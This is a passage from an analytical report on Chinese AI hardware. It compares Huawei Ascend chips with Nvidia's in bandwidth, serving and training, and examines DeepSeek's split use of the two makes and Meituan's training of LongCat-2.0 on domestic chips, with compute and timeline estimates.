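Huawei's gap with Nvidia is smaller in bandwidth than in arithmetic because much of a chip's bandwidth comes from its HBM. A 950DT with 96 GB has about 42 GB/s of bandwidth per gigabyte of memory, while Nvidia's B300, with 288 GB and 8 TB/s, has 28. Arithmetic speed depends on the processor, where Nvidia benefits from TSMC's current process, which fits about twice as many transistors into a square millimetre as SMIC's best. Bandwidth has also improved more slowly than arithmetic, so a lag of three or four years leaves Huawei less far behind in bandwidth. In 2028, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would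 be about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic but 3.2% in bandwidth, which matters more for decode.

These numbers are rough. Reports of how much memory Nvidia will put in its 2028 chip range from 192 GB to 1 TB. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, but Nvidia may change the amount. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia stays more than 20 times ahead.

More memory would raise Huawei's output but leave it far below Nvidia's. If Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much memory as it gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. It also describes an optimistic scenario for 2030 in which China's memory makers start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents,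 less than a fifth of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028.

### Huawei's road map

Huawei now plans to release the 960DT in early 2027, three quarters earlier than previously planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter of that year, one quarter early. Rotating chairman David Wang gave these dates in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). 杨 reports that the 970 and 980 will follow in 2028 and 2029, each with double the arithmetic speed of the previous generation.

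Releasing the 960DT earlier won't relieve the memory shortage. With 288 GB, it needs as much HBM as three of the smaller 950DTs, but has only 2.4 times the bandwidth of one and about twice the arithmetic speed. The HBM in 240,000 of the smaller 950DTs would be enough for 80,000 960DTs, which together would have 20% less bandwidth and about a third less arithmetic speed. The 960DTs would still be easier to build into a large training cluster, because the work would be spread over fewer chips.

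Processor yield will be a bigger problem for later chips. Huawei plans a fourfold gain in speed from the 950 to the 970, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, and a failed package wastes the good dies and memory inside it.

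Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits. Huawei is starting with phone chips, whose small dies make the yield problem manageable. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of all two-layer stacks of the 137 mm² phone chip would work, but only 1–2% of two-layer stacks of an 800 mm² die would. The first Ascend built this way is due in 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack processor layers in 2028, on a much denser process.

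## DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips for training and Ascend chips for serving

A Chinese developer with some Nvidia chips, but not enough for all its work, can use them for training and serve its finished models on Ascend chips. DeepSeek appears to do this. It adopted this arrangement after it tried and failed to train a model on Ascend chips.

### The failed R2 run

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged the company to switch from Nvidia's chips to Ascends, the *Financial Times* reported that August. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascends but ran into persistent technical problems and never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek delayed R2 and went back to Nvidia's chips for training.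 The engineers had more success getting Ascends to run inference, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

SiliconANGLE also reports complaints that Ascend chips were unstable, exchanged data more slowly than Nvidia's and came with inferior software. Instability and slow data exchange hurt training more than serving.

R2's delay may have had causes other than the Ascend chips. In June 2025 The Information blamed US restrictions on Nvidia's H20 and reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with R2's performance. According to TechNode's (2025) summary of that story, DeepSeek trained R1 on 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including 30,000 H20s. Many users ran R1 on H20s, so the shortage affected serving too.

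DeepSeek still kept preparing its models for Chinese hardware. In August 2025 it released V3.1 in a number format it had optimised for "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", Fortune (2025) reports.

### V4 on Ascend from the first day

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend. According to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, Chinese chipmakers could test V4 before the release, but the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD could not.

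Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, a SemiAnalysis study, that part of DeepSeek's paid service has run on Huawei chips since V4's first day. Huawei published a guide to running V4 on Ascend that day, with performance figures. Its software runs independent calculations at the same time, and a small processor on the chip schedules the work for V4's sparse attention, so the chip doesn't have to wait for the server's CPU. Huawei demonstrated this on the 950DT, which wasn't due in volume until late 2026, so most of DeepSeek's early Ascend traffic probably ran on other Ascend chips.

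When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software ran them well on the first day. Huawei's software also did so for V4. AMD's MI355X initially ran V4 at one or two tokens per second for each user. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had raised its throughput more than a hundredfold, almost entirely by replacing generic PyTorch steps with kernels written for the chip.

AMD's experience gives a rough idea of what an operator with stolen weights would face on Ascend. The operator would have had no early access to the model, and the model would not have been designed for Ascend. A skilled team that knew the chip might still reach reasonable speed in weeks rather than years. But AMD's team also had DeepSeek's technical report and public code to work from, which the operator might lack.

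One of Nvidia's serving programs had a kernel built for models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro uses 7,168. For more than a week, the program ran V4-Pro without crashing but produced invalid text. Yu's team encountered the same kind of silent fault on Ascend.

It is less clear how much of V4's training DeepSeek did on Ascend. Reuters reported that some of it ran on Ascend chips, but Huawei didn't specify which stage, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. Post-training is the most likely stage. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes another team's post-training of V4-Flash on Huawei's 910C, including a stable run of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples.

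DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes the company's deterministic training kernels in terms of streaming multiprocessors, the cores of an Nvidia GPU. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also think DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs.

### DeepInfer and the effect of caching

DeepInfer is the program DeepSeek uses to serve its models at scale. DeepSeek first released it on 20 October 2026, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December, DeepSeek added the code it uses on Ascends in production. It also published measurements of V4.1 Flash, a newer version of its smaller model, running on 950DTs during two hours of live service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production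 inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

The table gives the figures from 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average input | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Median time to the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Output speed per stream | 137.9 tokens per second |
| Prefill per chip, new tokens only | 26,030 tokens per second |
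| Prefill per chip, counting cached tokens | 929,600 tokens per second |
| Revenue per chip at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan per hour |

The chips could take in 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, in about a quarter of a second because they had already processed nearly all of that text in earlier requests and stored its keys and values. Only 2.8% of an average input, or about 2,760 tokens, was new. At 26,030 tokens per second, one chip would process the new tokens in about a tenth of a second, but would need nearly four seconds to process the whole input from scratch.

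The figure of 929,600 tokens per second is the same measurement with cached tokens included. It is 26,030 divided by 2.8%, the share of tokens that were new, so it reflects how DeepSeek's users work more than how fast the chip is. The cache was probably so effective because many of them run agents, which resend the whole history of a task at every step and add only a little. An operator whose users submitted long new documents would have to do up to 36 times as much prefill work per request.

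Even without the cache, the 950DT processed new text 4.6 times as fast as the 910C did in Huawei's R1 test. If V4.1 Flash is the same size as V4-Flash, it uses 13 billion weights per token, compared with R1's 37 billion, which explains most of the difference.

Caching doesn't raise the output speed, because the chip still has to read the stored keys and values as it generates each token. A user gets 138 tokens per second, about seven times the speed in the R1 test's main configuration. Part of that increase again comes from the smaller model. The published figures also leave out how many streams each chip handled at once, so nobody can calculate how many chips DeepSeek needs per user.

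The revenue figure suggests that the chips were fairly busy. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, converts it to $17.60 per hour. At that rate, a 950DT running around the clock would take about seven weeks to earn $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the chip, before subtracting the cost of power, networking and staff.

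In an announcement reproduced in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), DeepSeek ranks the system among the fastest and most economical in the world. DeepSeek gives no Nvidia results for the same model and does not say what share of its traffic runs on Ascend. The announcement is still good evidence that Ascend chips can serve a modern model quickly to paying customers. It also shows that some 950DTs had reached a Chinese customer by 1 December, despite the memory shortage.

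### Liang's four-to-one comparison

In July 2026 a record of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked. He reportedly told them that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, the generation that includes the B300. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* identifies the Huawei chips as Ascend 950s and says DeepSeek bought them mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused a fundraising round after the leak, reportedly because Liang was frustrated that the discussions had become public. This suggests that the record is largely genuine.

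Tech Buzz China and Cunningham tested the comparison with an engineering model of the hardware. They estimate that 16,000 Ascends serving only V4-Pro could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion input and output tokens a day, or 194 to 300 million per chip. For Nvidia, they use a benchmark in which a rack of 72 GB300s processed tokens at a rate of 79 billion a day, or about 1.1 billion per chip. One GB300 therefore does the work of 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends. They round this to between three and five, and Liang's ratio of four falls within both ranges.

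This comparison favours Nvidia. The benchmark used shorter prompts, faster settings and software tuned for Nvidia's chips. The Ascend estimate is also reduced to account for downtime and uneven demand, while the Nvidia figure comes from a test at full load. Without that reduction, the Ascends would process 6.9 trillion tokens a day, and the ratio would fall to about 2.5.

Token counts can also be misleading if the two sides treat caching differently. A single 950DT doing prefill for V4.1 Flash at 929,600 tokens per second would process 80 billion tokens in a day, almost all of them from the cache. That is slightly more than the total for the whole Nvidia rack in the benchmark.

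Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that its paid services process 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The 16,000 Ascends could handle 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly served V4-Flash. They make up only about 1% of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. V4-Flash is small, so a frontier American model might need many more chips for the same traffic.

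### Why the ratio changes with the work

Liang's figure holds for serving but not for other uses of the chips. The table applies the three ratios from Tech Buzz China and Cunningham to DeepSeek's allocation.

| Use | Ascends needed to match one GB300 | GB300s that 16,000 Ascends would match |
|---|---|---|
| Holding and reading data in memory | about 2 | 8,000 |
| Serving | 3 to 5 | 3,200 to 5,300 |
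| Frontier training | 8 to 10 | 1,600 to 2,000 |

The memory ratio compares the B300 with the larger 950DT, and it is worse for Huawei's other new chips. The smaller 950DT has a third of the B300's capacity, and the 950PR has a fifth of the B300's bandwidth. Few 950DTs could have been available when Liang spoke, so DeepSeek's 16,000 chips may have included many 950PRs.

Serving depends on both bandwidth, where Nvidia leads by a factor of 2, and rated 8-bit speed, where it leads by a factor of 4.5, so a serving ratio between 2 and 4.5 is plausible. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham model the 950DT directly and get a ratio of 2.9 to 3.3. They also estimate that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300 and roughly a third as much as the 910C.

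In training, rated arithmetic speed accounts for about half of Nvidia's lead. The rest, a further factor of about two, comes from the time Ascend clusters lose to communication, failures and restarts. This is the least certain of the three ratios because few developers have trained large models on Ascend and published how efficiently the chips ran.

A developer with both kinds of chip therefore gets the most from its Nvidia chips by using them for training. Suppose it has 4,000 GB300s and 16,000 Ascends. With the GB300s training and the Ascends serving, it has the equivalent of 4,000 GB300s for each job. If it swapped them, its serving capacity would stay about the same, but its training capacity would fall by at least half.

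### Moving a model between the two kinds of chip

To move a trained model to Ascend, the developer converts its weights to a number format the chip supports, divides them among a different number of chips, and obtains Ascend kernels for every operator the model uses. The model stays the same, apart from small rounding differences. Users' requests are independent, so the company serving the model can send some to Nvidia chips and others to Ascend chips.

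Serving V4 on Ascend requires only the kernels that turn input into predictions. Training also requires kernels that work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and an optimizer, the part of the training program that uses those results to update the weights. V4's optimizer, Muon, needs all the proposed changes to a matrix at once, but the usual way of dividing optimizer work across chips can split a matrix between them. DeepSeek therefore had to devise its own way of distributing the matrices.

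Reinforcement learning can use both kinds of chip. Generating rollouts, the model's attempts at each task, is ordinary inference, so Ascend chips can do it while Nvidia chips do the training. The Ascend chips send the finished text to the Nvidia chips, which send back the updated weights, close to a terabyte for V4-Pro.

Rollouts can also be scheduled around user traffic because no user is waiting for them. According to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek logs every token of a rollout as the model generates it, so the system can interrupt the rollout when it needs the chips for something else and later continue from the same token. An operator could therefore run rollouts on its serving chips when few users are online.

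Using both Nvidia and Ascend chips has one likely disadvantage for reinforcement learning, which is more stable when the chips that generate the rollouts and the chips that update the weights calculate the same probabilities for each token. DeepSeek wrote its kernels so that training and inference produce bitwise identical results, however many requests share a batch. Different makes of chip may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so results from Nvidia and Ascend chips probably wouldn't match exactly. How much harm this would do is uncertain.

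### Hiding communication behind arithmetic

DeepSeek overlaps communication between experts with computation, as Huawei's engineers did in the R1 test. It also worked out how fast the network must be for that communication to add no time.

In V4-Pro, a list of *h* numbers represents each token. Sending it to an expert takes *h* bytes at 8 bits per number, and returning the result takes 2*h* bytes at 16 bits, for a total of 3*h*. The expert multiplies the token by three matrices, each with *h* × *d* weights, where *d* is the expert's internal width. At two operations per weight, that comes to 6*hd* operations. With an arithmetic speed of *C* and a network bandwidth of *B*, the communication takes no longer than the arithmetic if

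*3h/B ≤ 6hd/C*, or *C/B ≤ 2d*

V4-Pro's experts have a width of 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. Each gigabyte per second of network bandwidth supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and more bandwidth than that brings little benefit.

On paper, Ascend chips easily meet this condition, partly because they compute slowly. The 910C does about 1.5 petaflops and can send 400 GB/s, which is 3,750 operations per byte. The 950DT does 1 petaflop and can send about 1 TB/s, which is 1,000 operations per byte. A B300 does 5,000 operations per byte over the 900 GB/s links inside its rack, but 45,000 at the 100 GB/s available between racks, far above the limit.

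Networks don't always reach their rated speed in practice. In Huawei's R1 test, each half of a 910C sent tokens to experts at only 54 GB/s when the test used 256 halves. At that rate, a chip running at its full rated speed would do about 14,000 operations for every byte sent, so the network would slow it down.

DeepSeek's software overlaps calculation and communication by dividing the experts into small groups. While the chips calculate one group's results, they receive the next group's tokens and send back the previous group's results. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The overlap made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a version without it, and work with small batches, such as rollouts, up to 1.96 times as fast.

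The rule covers only the traffic to and from the experts, so a network that meets it may still be too slow for training.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

Much less is known about how China's largest internet companies divide their chips. Liang told investors that Huawei had sold more chips to "bigger internet companies" than to DeepSeek, which ChinaTalk takes to mean ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. If that is right, each may have more than 16,000 Ascend 950s. Liang also said these companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably Nvidia chips that US rules bar from sale to China.

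ByteDance and Alibaba probably want their Ascends mainly for serving. Reuters reported that both companies favoured the 950PR, which Huawei built for prefill and recommendation systems rather than training. ByteDance is also keen to buy chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker, according to Patel and colleagues. None of these reports gives the share of any company's training or serving that runs on Chinese chips, and they contain even less about Tencent.

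Government guidance pushes all of these companies towards domestic chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that Beijing warned Chinese AI firms in August 2025 against buying H20s, citing security and quality. Fortune reports that Beijing moved to restrict purchases after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the United States doesn't sell China even its third-best chips. The H20 is mainly a serving chip, so a company that followed the warning would have needed replacements first for serving, which Ascends do best.

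## Meituan's training of LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips

DeepSeek served its models on Ascend chips but failed to train R2 on them in 2025. On 30 June 2026, Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released LongCat-2.0, which it says it trained from scratch on Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and uses about 48 billion of them per token. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used Chinese chips only for V4-Pro's inference, while Meituan says it also used them for pre-training. According to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, Meituan calls LongCat-2.0 the world's first trillion-parameter model trained and run entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips.

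### The size of the run

Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, puts the training text at more than 35 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, pre-training took about

*6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations*

A dense model with 1.6 trillion weights would have needed 33 times as many. The formula leaves out attention and some smaller parts of the model, so it gives only the rough size of the run.

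Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 chips would take about 33 days to do this work. They assume that the chips are Huawei's 910B or similar, that utilization is 30%, and that failures, restarts and communication delays leave only 40% to 75% of the time productive. A 910B, taken as half of a 910C, is rated at about 390 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30% of that speed, 50,000 of them would finish in 20 days without interruptions, or in about 33 days if 60% of the time were productive.

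Meituan's own figures fit this total. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's account, says that pre-training took more than a month. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports a steady rate of more than 1 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, 35 trillion tokens would take up to 35 days.

At a trillion tokens a day, each of 50,000 chips would perform about 67 trillion useful operations per second, or 17% of a 910B's rated speed. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham get nearly the same result by multiplying 30% utilization by 60% productive time. But if the "steady" rate describes days without serious interruptions, the chips were running at about 17% utilization and losing little time to faults. xyzlabs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* repeats a figure of over 30% from a Chinese article, which could be right if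 much of the cluster was out of action on a typical day. Meituan has published too little to show which utilization figure is correct.

By the same engineering model, 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s would have finished the run in about two days.

### Which chips Meituan used

Meituan calls the chips it used "AI ASICs", meaning chips designed for one kind of work, and doesn't name the maker. Shen notes that Meituan credits Huawei's HCCL, a library for passing data between Ascend chips, with making the training more stable. This strongly suggests that Huawei made the chips.

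The chip model is harder to identify. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* reports that memory was Meituan's main bottleneck, because each chip had much less than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that Meituan can't have used the 910C, with 128 GB, or any of the 950 series. That leaves the 910B, with 64 GB, or a similar chip from another Chinese maker.

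Other reports name the 910C. According to xyzlabs, this comes from developers' guesses based on network card speed and 64 GB of memory per die. Each 910C has two such dies, so if Meituan counted dies rather than chips, the memory figure fits the 910C as well as the 910B.

The cluster's layout suggests that Meituan used 910Cs. According to Tabbit, the chips sit in "superpods" of up to 48 machines. Ascend servers usually hold eight chips, so 48 of them would hold 384, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which uses 910Cs. If Meituan counted each of the 910C's two dies as a processor, its 50,000 processors would be about 25,000 910Cs in 65 superpods. The estimates of speed and time would hardly change, because one die is about as fast as a 910B. If Meituan used 50,000 whole 910Cs, they ran at about 9% of their rated speed.

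Even the number of chips is a little uncertain. As eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0* points out, Meituan's announcement mentions more than 50,000 chips in one place and tens of thousands of superpods in another. The second figure must be a mistake, because ten thousand full superpods would hold 3.8 million chips, more than estimates of Huawei's entire output from 2024 to 2026.

### Training with little memory per chip

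Training takes far more memory than serving. A common method stores each weight and its gradient in two bytes each. It adds a four-byte copy of the weight for precise updates and at least four bytes for the optimizer's running average of past gradients. At 12 bytes per weight, a single copy of LongCat-2.0 would occupy about 19 TB, enough to fill 300 chips with 64 GB each. The chips also have to store activations until they have computed the gradients.

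Meituan therefore divided the work in six ways at once, as Tabbit describes.

| Form of parallelism | What it divides among the chips |
|---|---|
| Data | The training text, with each group of chips working on its own share |
| Tensor | The matrices within a layer |
| Pipeline | The layers, with earlier and later ones on different chips |
| Expert | The experts within a layer |
| Context | A single long text, cut into stretches |
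| Embedding | A large table of stored token patterns |

The first five are standard. Meituan added the sixth for a part of LongCat-2.0 that most models lack. An ordinary model looks up each token in a table to get its list of numbers. LongCat-2.0 also has a second table, with 135 billion weights, for sequences of up to five tokens, so a common phrase can have its own entry.

A lookup needs almost no arithmetic, which suits a slow chip, but the table makes the memory shortage worse. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 270 GB, more than four of these chips can hold together. Meituan also used the table because, according to xyzlabs, giving the experts another 135 billion weights brought almost no improvement, since the model already used only about 3% of its expert weights for each token. Meituan found that the table helps as long as it makes up a small part of the model, and in LongCat-2.0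 it makes up about 8%.

Other measures did save memory. Meituan divided the optimizer's data among groups of chips instead of giving each group a full copy. The training program also discarded some activations and recomputed them when needed, which required extra arithmetic. When a chip still ran out of memory, the program automatically moved data off it.

Some tokens also get less computation than others. Each layer includes "zero-computation" experts, which return a token unchanged. The router can send easy tokens to them, so the number of active weights ranges from 33 billion to 56 billion.

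LongCat-2.0's sparse attention cuts arithmetic and scattered reads from memory. Meituan started from DeepSeek's method, in which a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens and picks which ones to read. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, and the tokens it picks may lie far apart in memory. Meituan made it favour tokens stored next to each other, which a chip can read in one go. Neighbouring layers tend to pick the same tokens, so several of them share one set of choices. The indexer can also score whole blocks of text first, then score individual tokens only in the best blocks. Meituan trained the model on million-token texts totalling hundreds of billions of tokens, spreading each text over more than 512 processors.

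Chips within a superpod have fast direct connections, while traffic between superpods runs over RoCE, a fast form of Ethernet, according to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips*. Meituan says that organising the cluster this way raised pre-training throughput by about 30%. The model's design also helps, because each layer runs an ordinary dense block alongside the experts, which gives the chips arithmetic to do while tokens travel to the experts and back.

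### Faults during the run

If each chip had averaged only one fault every five years, Meituan's cluster would still have had about 900 faults in 33 days. Its software detected faulty parts, moved traffic away from them and could continue training when the number of chips changed. According to 杨, these measures cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70%, and other changes improved utilization by a factor of 1.5. Meituan does not give the original failure rate or utilization.

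Meituan also guarded against silent errors. It wrote operators that always give the same result for the same input, so a different answer from a repeated calculation reveals a fault. It checked memory for flipped bits and summed long lists of numbers in a fixed order to limit rounding errors.

Meituan says it never had to roll back the training run and that the model's loss never jumped beyond recovery. This probably means it never had to discard any training because the model had gone wrong. The run could still have stopped briefly hundreds of times and restarted from the last checkpoint each time.

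Meituan has disclosed less about training LongCat-2.0 than it did about its previous large model. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes pre-training a model with 560 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, with the cluster available 98.48% of the time. Meituan has not published the cluster availability, exact duration or utilization for LongCat-2.0. VESSL AI notes that the only account of the model's training is a company blog post.

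No outsider has confirmed that the run used only Chinese chips. Meituan has released the weights, but they don't show which chips were used. The company also had access to Nvidia hardware, since it measured LongCat-Flash's serving speed on H800s. Its claim covers the full training run and large-scale deployment, so earlier experiments on Nvidia chips would not contradict it. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find the account technically feasible and consistent. Its details about memory and networking are also what one would expect from engineers who had worked with Ascends.

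### Other training on Ascend chips

LongCat-2.0 is the largest known pre-training run on Chinese chips, but not the first large one. In April 2025, *Import AI 409* (Clark, 2025) reported that Huawei had trained a model on more than 8,000 Ascend chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham take their 30% utilization figure from Pangu Ultra, which Huawei trained on roughly 6,000 chips. The two chip counts are probably for different Pangu models. Huawei's engineers tuned the Pangu Ultra run carefully and used about an eighth as many chips as Meituan, so 30% may be optimistic for an outside company with 50,000 chips.

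*SLAI T-Rex* reports more detailed measurements from the July 2026 post-training of DeepSeek-V4 on the 910C. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute updated all 1.6 trillion weights of V4-Pro on CloudMatrix384 hardware. Utilization was 11.67% with the publicly available training recipe. The team raised it to 34.22% by dividing the model among the chips differently, coordinating the chips better with the servers' CPUs, and rewriting slow kernels.

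The team profiled the original recipe and found that communication took up 52.2% of the time the chips spent running kernels. The table breaks down that communication by cause.

| Cause of communication | Share of communication time |
|---|---|
| Combining results from split matrices and from groups working on different data | 48.4% |
| Passing data between groups of layers | 36.7% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 14.5% |
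| Other | 0.4% |

The supernode's fast network kept delays from traffic to and from the experts small, although this traffic is often the main worry with mixture-of-experts models. Most of the delay came from combining results and passing data between groups of layers. Chips also stood idle when one group of layers had more work than the next.

Among the calculations, sparse attention took about a quarter of the time, more than all the large matrix multiplications together. The matrix multiplications kept the chip's matrix unit busy more than 90% of the time, but the arithmetic units were mostly idle in the sparse-attention kernels because the chip was collecting scattered pieces of data. Meituan's changes to the indexer address this problem. To speed up such kernels, the Shenzhen team built an AI agent that rewrites them, with a mathematical solver to choose how to split the data.

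The team trained the models to improve at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes, first on documents from the field and then on 10,000 worked examples. V4-Flash's average score on four tests rose from 60.5% to 71.8%, about four points above OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, and V4-Pro's rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. A developer with an existing model of this size can therefore retrain all of it on Ascends, including the stages that resemble pre-training rather than inference. But this kind of post-training uses far less text than pre-training, so it is little evidence of whether a cluster can keep running for months.

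### How good LongCat-2.0 is

In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 performed close to leading American models on some tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, it scored 59.5, just above the 58.6 that Meituan lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes that the model did worse than GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini on several tests of reasoning and of following instructions.

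Independent results are much weaker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Meituan reports 88.9%, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 78%. The firm also combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. LLMBase, which republishes the firm's data, lists LongCat-2.0 at 33.5, while Opper's *LongCat 2.0* lists it at 19.7. The firm may have revised the index between the two listings. The table shows both figures alongside the scores that codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* and Willison (2026) report for other models from the summer of 2026.

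| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 58.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | DeepSeek | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | 52 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 33.5 or 19.7 |

LongCat-2.0 is far behind on either figure, though the scores may come from different versions of the index, so small gaps mean little. Even a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, few enough to fit on a single 910B, scored much higher. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham place LongCat-2.0 near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models.

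DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active weights, on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than Meituan used, so a shortage of computing power in the final run doesn't explain DeepSeek's lead. Better data, methods and post-training are more likely reasons. Meituan's team has existed only since 2023. Chips could still matter indirectly, if they limited how many experiments Meituan could run beforehand.

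Developers used LongCat-2.0 heavily before its launch, when Meituan offered it anonymously as "Owl Alpha" on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. It processed about 10 trillion tokens a month there, according to Tabbit. But it was free at the time, so its popularity is weak evidence of quality.

### What a frontier run takes now

LongCat-2.0's 10²⁵ operations are closer to the computing behind frontier models than many people had assumed. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic didn't give a figure for each model, so 10²⁶ is only an upper limit for most of them, and there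 is no stated limit for the rest.

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on the index. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated that a training run of that size takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 49 days on 50,000 950DTs. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a little over four times as large, would take about 200 days on those chips and most of a year on Meituan's existing cluster.

Training in 49 days would require each 950DT to do about 113 trillion useful operations per second, or 11% of its rated 8-bit speed. That is 1.7 times the speed each of Meituan's processors seems to have reached. This speed is a reasonable guess for a newer chip, but nobody has yet shown it on a large cluster of 950DTs.

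The final run may be a fifth or less of the total once experiments and post-training are included. The table shows the 49-day estimate scaled to runs of other sizes, with the final run taken as exactly a fifth of the total.

| Final run | Operations | Days on 50,000 950DTs, final run only | Days including all other work | 950DTs needed to do everything in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 100 | 14,000 |
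| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 49 | 245 | 34,000 |
| Kaplan's ceiling | 10²⁶ | 204 | 1,020 | 140,000 |

These are central estimates. At the slow end of Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's range, everything would take three times as long. They themselves suggest that developing a model like K3 mostly on Chinese hardware would take 50,000 to 100,000 950-series chips for much of a year.

K3-sized training therefore looks possible for one well-supplied Chinese developer. A programme built around a 10²⁶ run would use nearly half of the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, or more than Huawei's entire output if it made only the 100,000 it reportedly planned. The developer could do the smaller experiments and much of the post-training on other chips, leaving the 950DTs for the final run. Finishing that run in 90 days would still require about 113,000 950DTs in one cluster, more than twice as many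 chips as Meituan says it used.

Developers with a choice of chips haven't followed Meituan. Moonshot, like DeepSeek, still seems to reserve its Nvidia chips for its most important training runs, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. With 50,000 GB300s, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about three weeks instead of 200 days, leaving the team time to correct a mistake and train again. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If so, slower chips would hurt a Chinese developer more by slowing the experiments that produce better algorithms than by slowing the final run.

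## Inference chips from Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese makers

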